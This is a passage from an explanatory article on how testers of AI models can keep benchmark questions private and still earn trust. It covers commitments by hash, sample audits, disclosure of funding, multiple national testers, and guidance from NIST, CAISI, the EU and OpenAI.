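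A tester can reduce the risk by publishing the full design only after the first comparison. CAISI's delay in describing PortBench had this effect, whatever the reason, but readers had to take the result on trust until they could judge the test.

### Publishing questions that models can't learn from

Al-Lawati and colleagues object that private tests make independent verification harder. They propose publishing every question in a form that a model can answer but can't learn from.

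The idea relies on a difference between how language models are trained and how they answer. To learn from a question, a model needs its tokens, because it learns by predicting each one from those before it. To answer, a model first turns the tokens into arrays of numbers, called keys and values, at each of its layers. It can then write the answer from these arrays and the last token's internal state, without going back to the text. The tester would publish the following for a question of *t* tokens and a model with *L* layers:

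- the keys and values for all *t* tokens at every layer
- the state of the last token after layer *L* − 1
- the correct answer in ordinary text, which is of little use without the question

Each model has its own internal arrays, so the tester would prepare the questions for one widely used "anchor" model. Anyone working with another model would use a few questions published as text to calculate a mathematical translation from the anchor model's arrays to their own model's, and could reuse it for later tests.

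This would let many people rerun a test, but it has serious problems as a way to compare companies. Anyone who runs the test needs access to a model's internal arrays, which developers of closed models don't give to outsiders. The translation will also work better for models that resemble the anchor. Very different models would receive garbled questions, so the scores would reflect the translation as well as ability.

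The questions may also be easy to recover. A model that can answer a question from the stored arrays can probably follow an added instruction to repeat it, so anyone with the anchor model could try to recover the text. Al-Lawati and colleagues require recovery to be difficult or uneconomical, and this attack looks cheap to run. Even if the attack failed, people couldn't read the questions to look for mistakes. They could only notice that capable models kept disagreeing with a published answer.

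### What testers can do to earn trust

The simplest remedy is to publish some sample questions. If outsiders find no mistakes in 12 random samples, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about 22% of the questions are faulty. That is a weak guarantee, but for a test as flawed as SWE-Bench Pro, with 30% of tasks broken, 12 random samples would include at least one broken task about 99% of the time. Samples picked by hand prove much less, since the tester will naturally choose good ones.

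A cryptographic commitment lets a tester prove that it didn't change the test after seeing the results. Before running any model, the tester combines the questions, answers and scoring rules with a long secret random number and publishes a hash, or short fingerprint, of the combination. The hash doesn't reveal the questions. When the tester retires the test, it releases the files and the random number, and anyone can recompute the hash and check that it matches the published one. If the tester hashes each question separately, it can also reveal some questions while keeping others hidden, and a public lottery draw could decide which ones to reveal.

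A published hash would also have let readers confirm that CAISI fixed its list of benchmarks in advance. But a hash shows only that the test stayed the same, not that it was any good. A dishonest tester could publish hashes of several versions and later reveal only the one it preferred, so testers have to state which comparison each hash belongs to when they publish it.

A tester can let outside experts audit the quality of its questions under a confidentiality agreement. The auditors can read a random sample instead of the whole set. If they found 30 faulty questions in a sample of 100, the faulty share of the whole set would probably be between 21% and 39%. With five reviewers for each question, as in OpenAI's audit, a sample of that size takes 500 reviews. However, the doubters have to trust the auditors. A Chinese company that suspects CAISI of favouring American models is unlikely to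 be reassured by an American auditor. Each additional reader also increases the risk of a leak.

A tester can publish who paid for its test, who owns it, which companies have seen which questions, and which of the companies it ranks are also its customers. Publishing this barely weakens the test's security. FrontierMath's contributors and readers lacked this information when OpenAI announced o3's score. Disclosure helps readers see which comparisons to doubt, though it doesn't remove a conflict of interest.

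Developers' influence on how testers run the models belongs on that list too. OpenAI asks outside testers to run its models at least once with Codex, its coding software, and suggests the open-source version as a possible shared harness for comparing different companies' agents. Codex may well get the best results from OpenAI's models. If it suits competitors' models less well, using it for all of them would favour OpenAI, even though every model ran with the same software.

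Testers can release questions they no longer use. Outsiders can then check the answer key and recalculate past scores, and if the retired sets turn out to be sound, the tester earns some trust for its current one. Released questions also help developers practise for new ones of the same kind. NIST often keeps its face recognition data secret even after a test is over, which protects the data for further use but leaves outsiders with no retired sets to check.

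The best remedy for suspicions of national favouritism is several testers, each with its own private questions. If testers in the United States, Britain and China all ranked the same models in the same order, it would be hard to attribute the ranking to one government's bias. The joint assessment by UK AISI and CAISI was a smaller step, because two allied governments worked together and published one set of results. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which produced *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), would be a natural organiser for a wider effort, but its members, nine countries and the European Union, don't include China.

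Separate tests will sometimes disagree, and Truong and colleagues worry that many private leaderboards with conflicting rankings would only confuse people. Some disagreement is unavoidable with small question sets, but testers can limit the rest by agreeing on what to measure and then writing their questions independently.

NIST's (2026) AI Technology Evaluation programme brings together private test sets from different owners. Outside organisations supply unpublished data and a task, developers supply models, and NIST runs the tests and publishes scores with their margins of error. The programme launched in July with three tests and results for a single model, and NIST hopes to reach hundreds of tests. Having many data suppliers makes it harder for any one of them to skew the overall results. Everyone still has to trust NIST to run the tests fairly, and CAISI is part of NIST.

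### What official guidance asks for

In January 2026, CAISI published a draft, NIST AI 800-2, for people who run automated tests of language models. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the draft as voluntary guidance meant to make evaluations more valid, transparent and reproducible.

The International Network built on that draft in July. The Network warns that models trained on a benchmark's contents "or formats" may score higher than they would on unseen material, and says testers can reduce the risk by keeping the questions, the answers or both private. Secrecy makes it harder to train a model on the contents but does little to prevent training on the format. The Network also advises testers to read a benchmark's questions themselves where possible. Testers who borrow someone else's private set may not be able to do that, and would then have to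 rely on the owner's word or an outside audit.

The European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out safety commitments for companies that sign it. According to the International Network, an appendix requires evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. This means a result should be correct for the test itself, carry over to real conditions and come out the same when someone repeats the work. Leaked questions undermine the first two, which is a reason to keep tests secret, but secrecy makes results harder to reproduce. A company could meet all three requirements by letting a second tester repeat the evaluation in confidence, though this wouldn't help the public check the result.

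OpenAI's advice to outside testers, from May 2026, is more specific about exposure. It recommends using private or newly written tasks where possible and checking whether models can reproduce details of a task before they solve it. It says reports should explain how the tester looked for contamination and handled confirmed cases, and should describe the tasks well enough for readers to understand which skills the test measures, as far as security and confidentiality allow. OpenAI also wants testers to treat broken tasks as a standard risk. Its list of what a report should contain doesn't include who paid for the test or which developers have already seen the questions.
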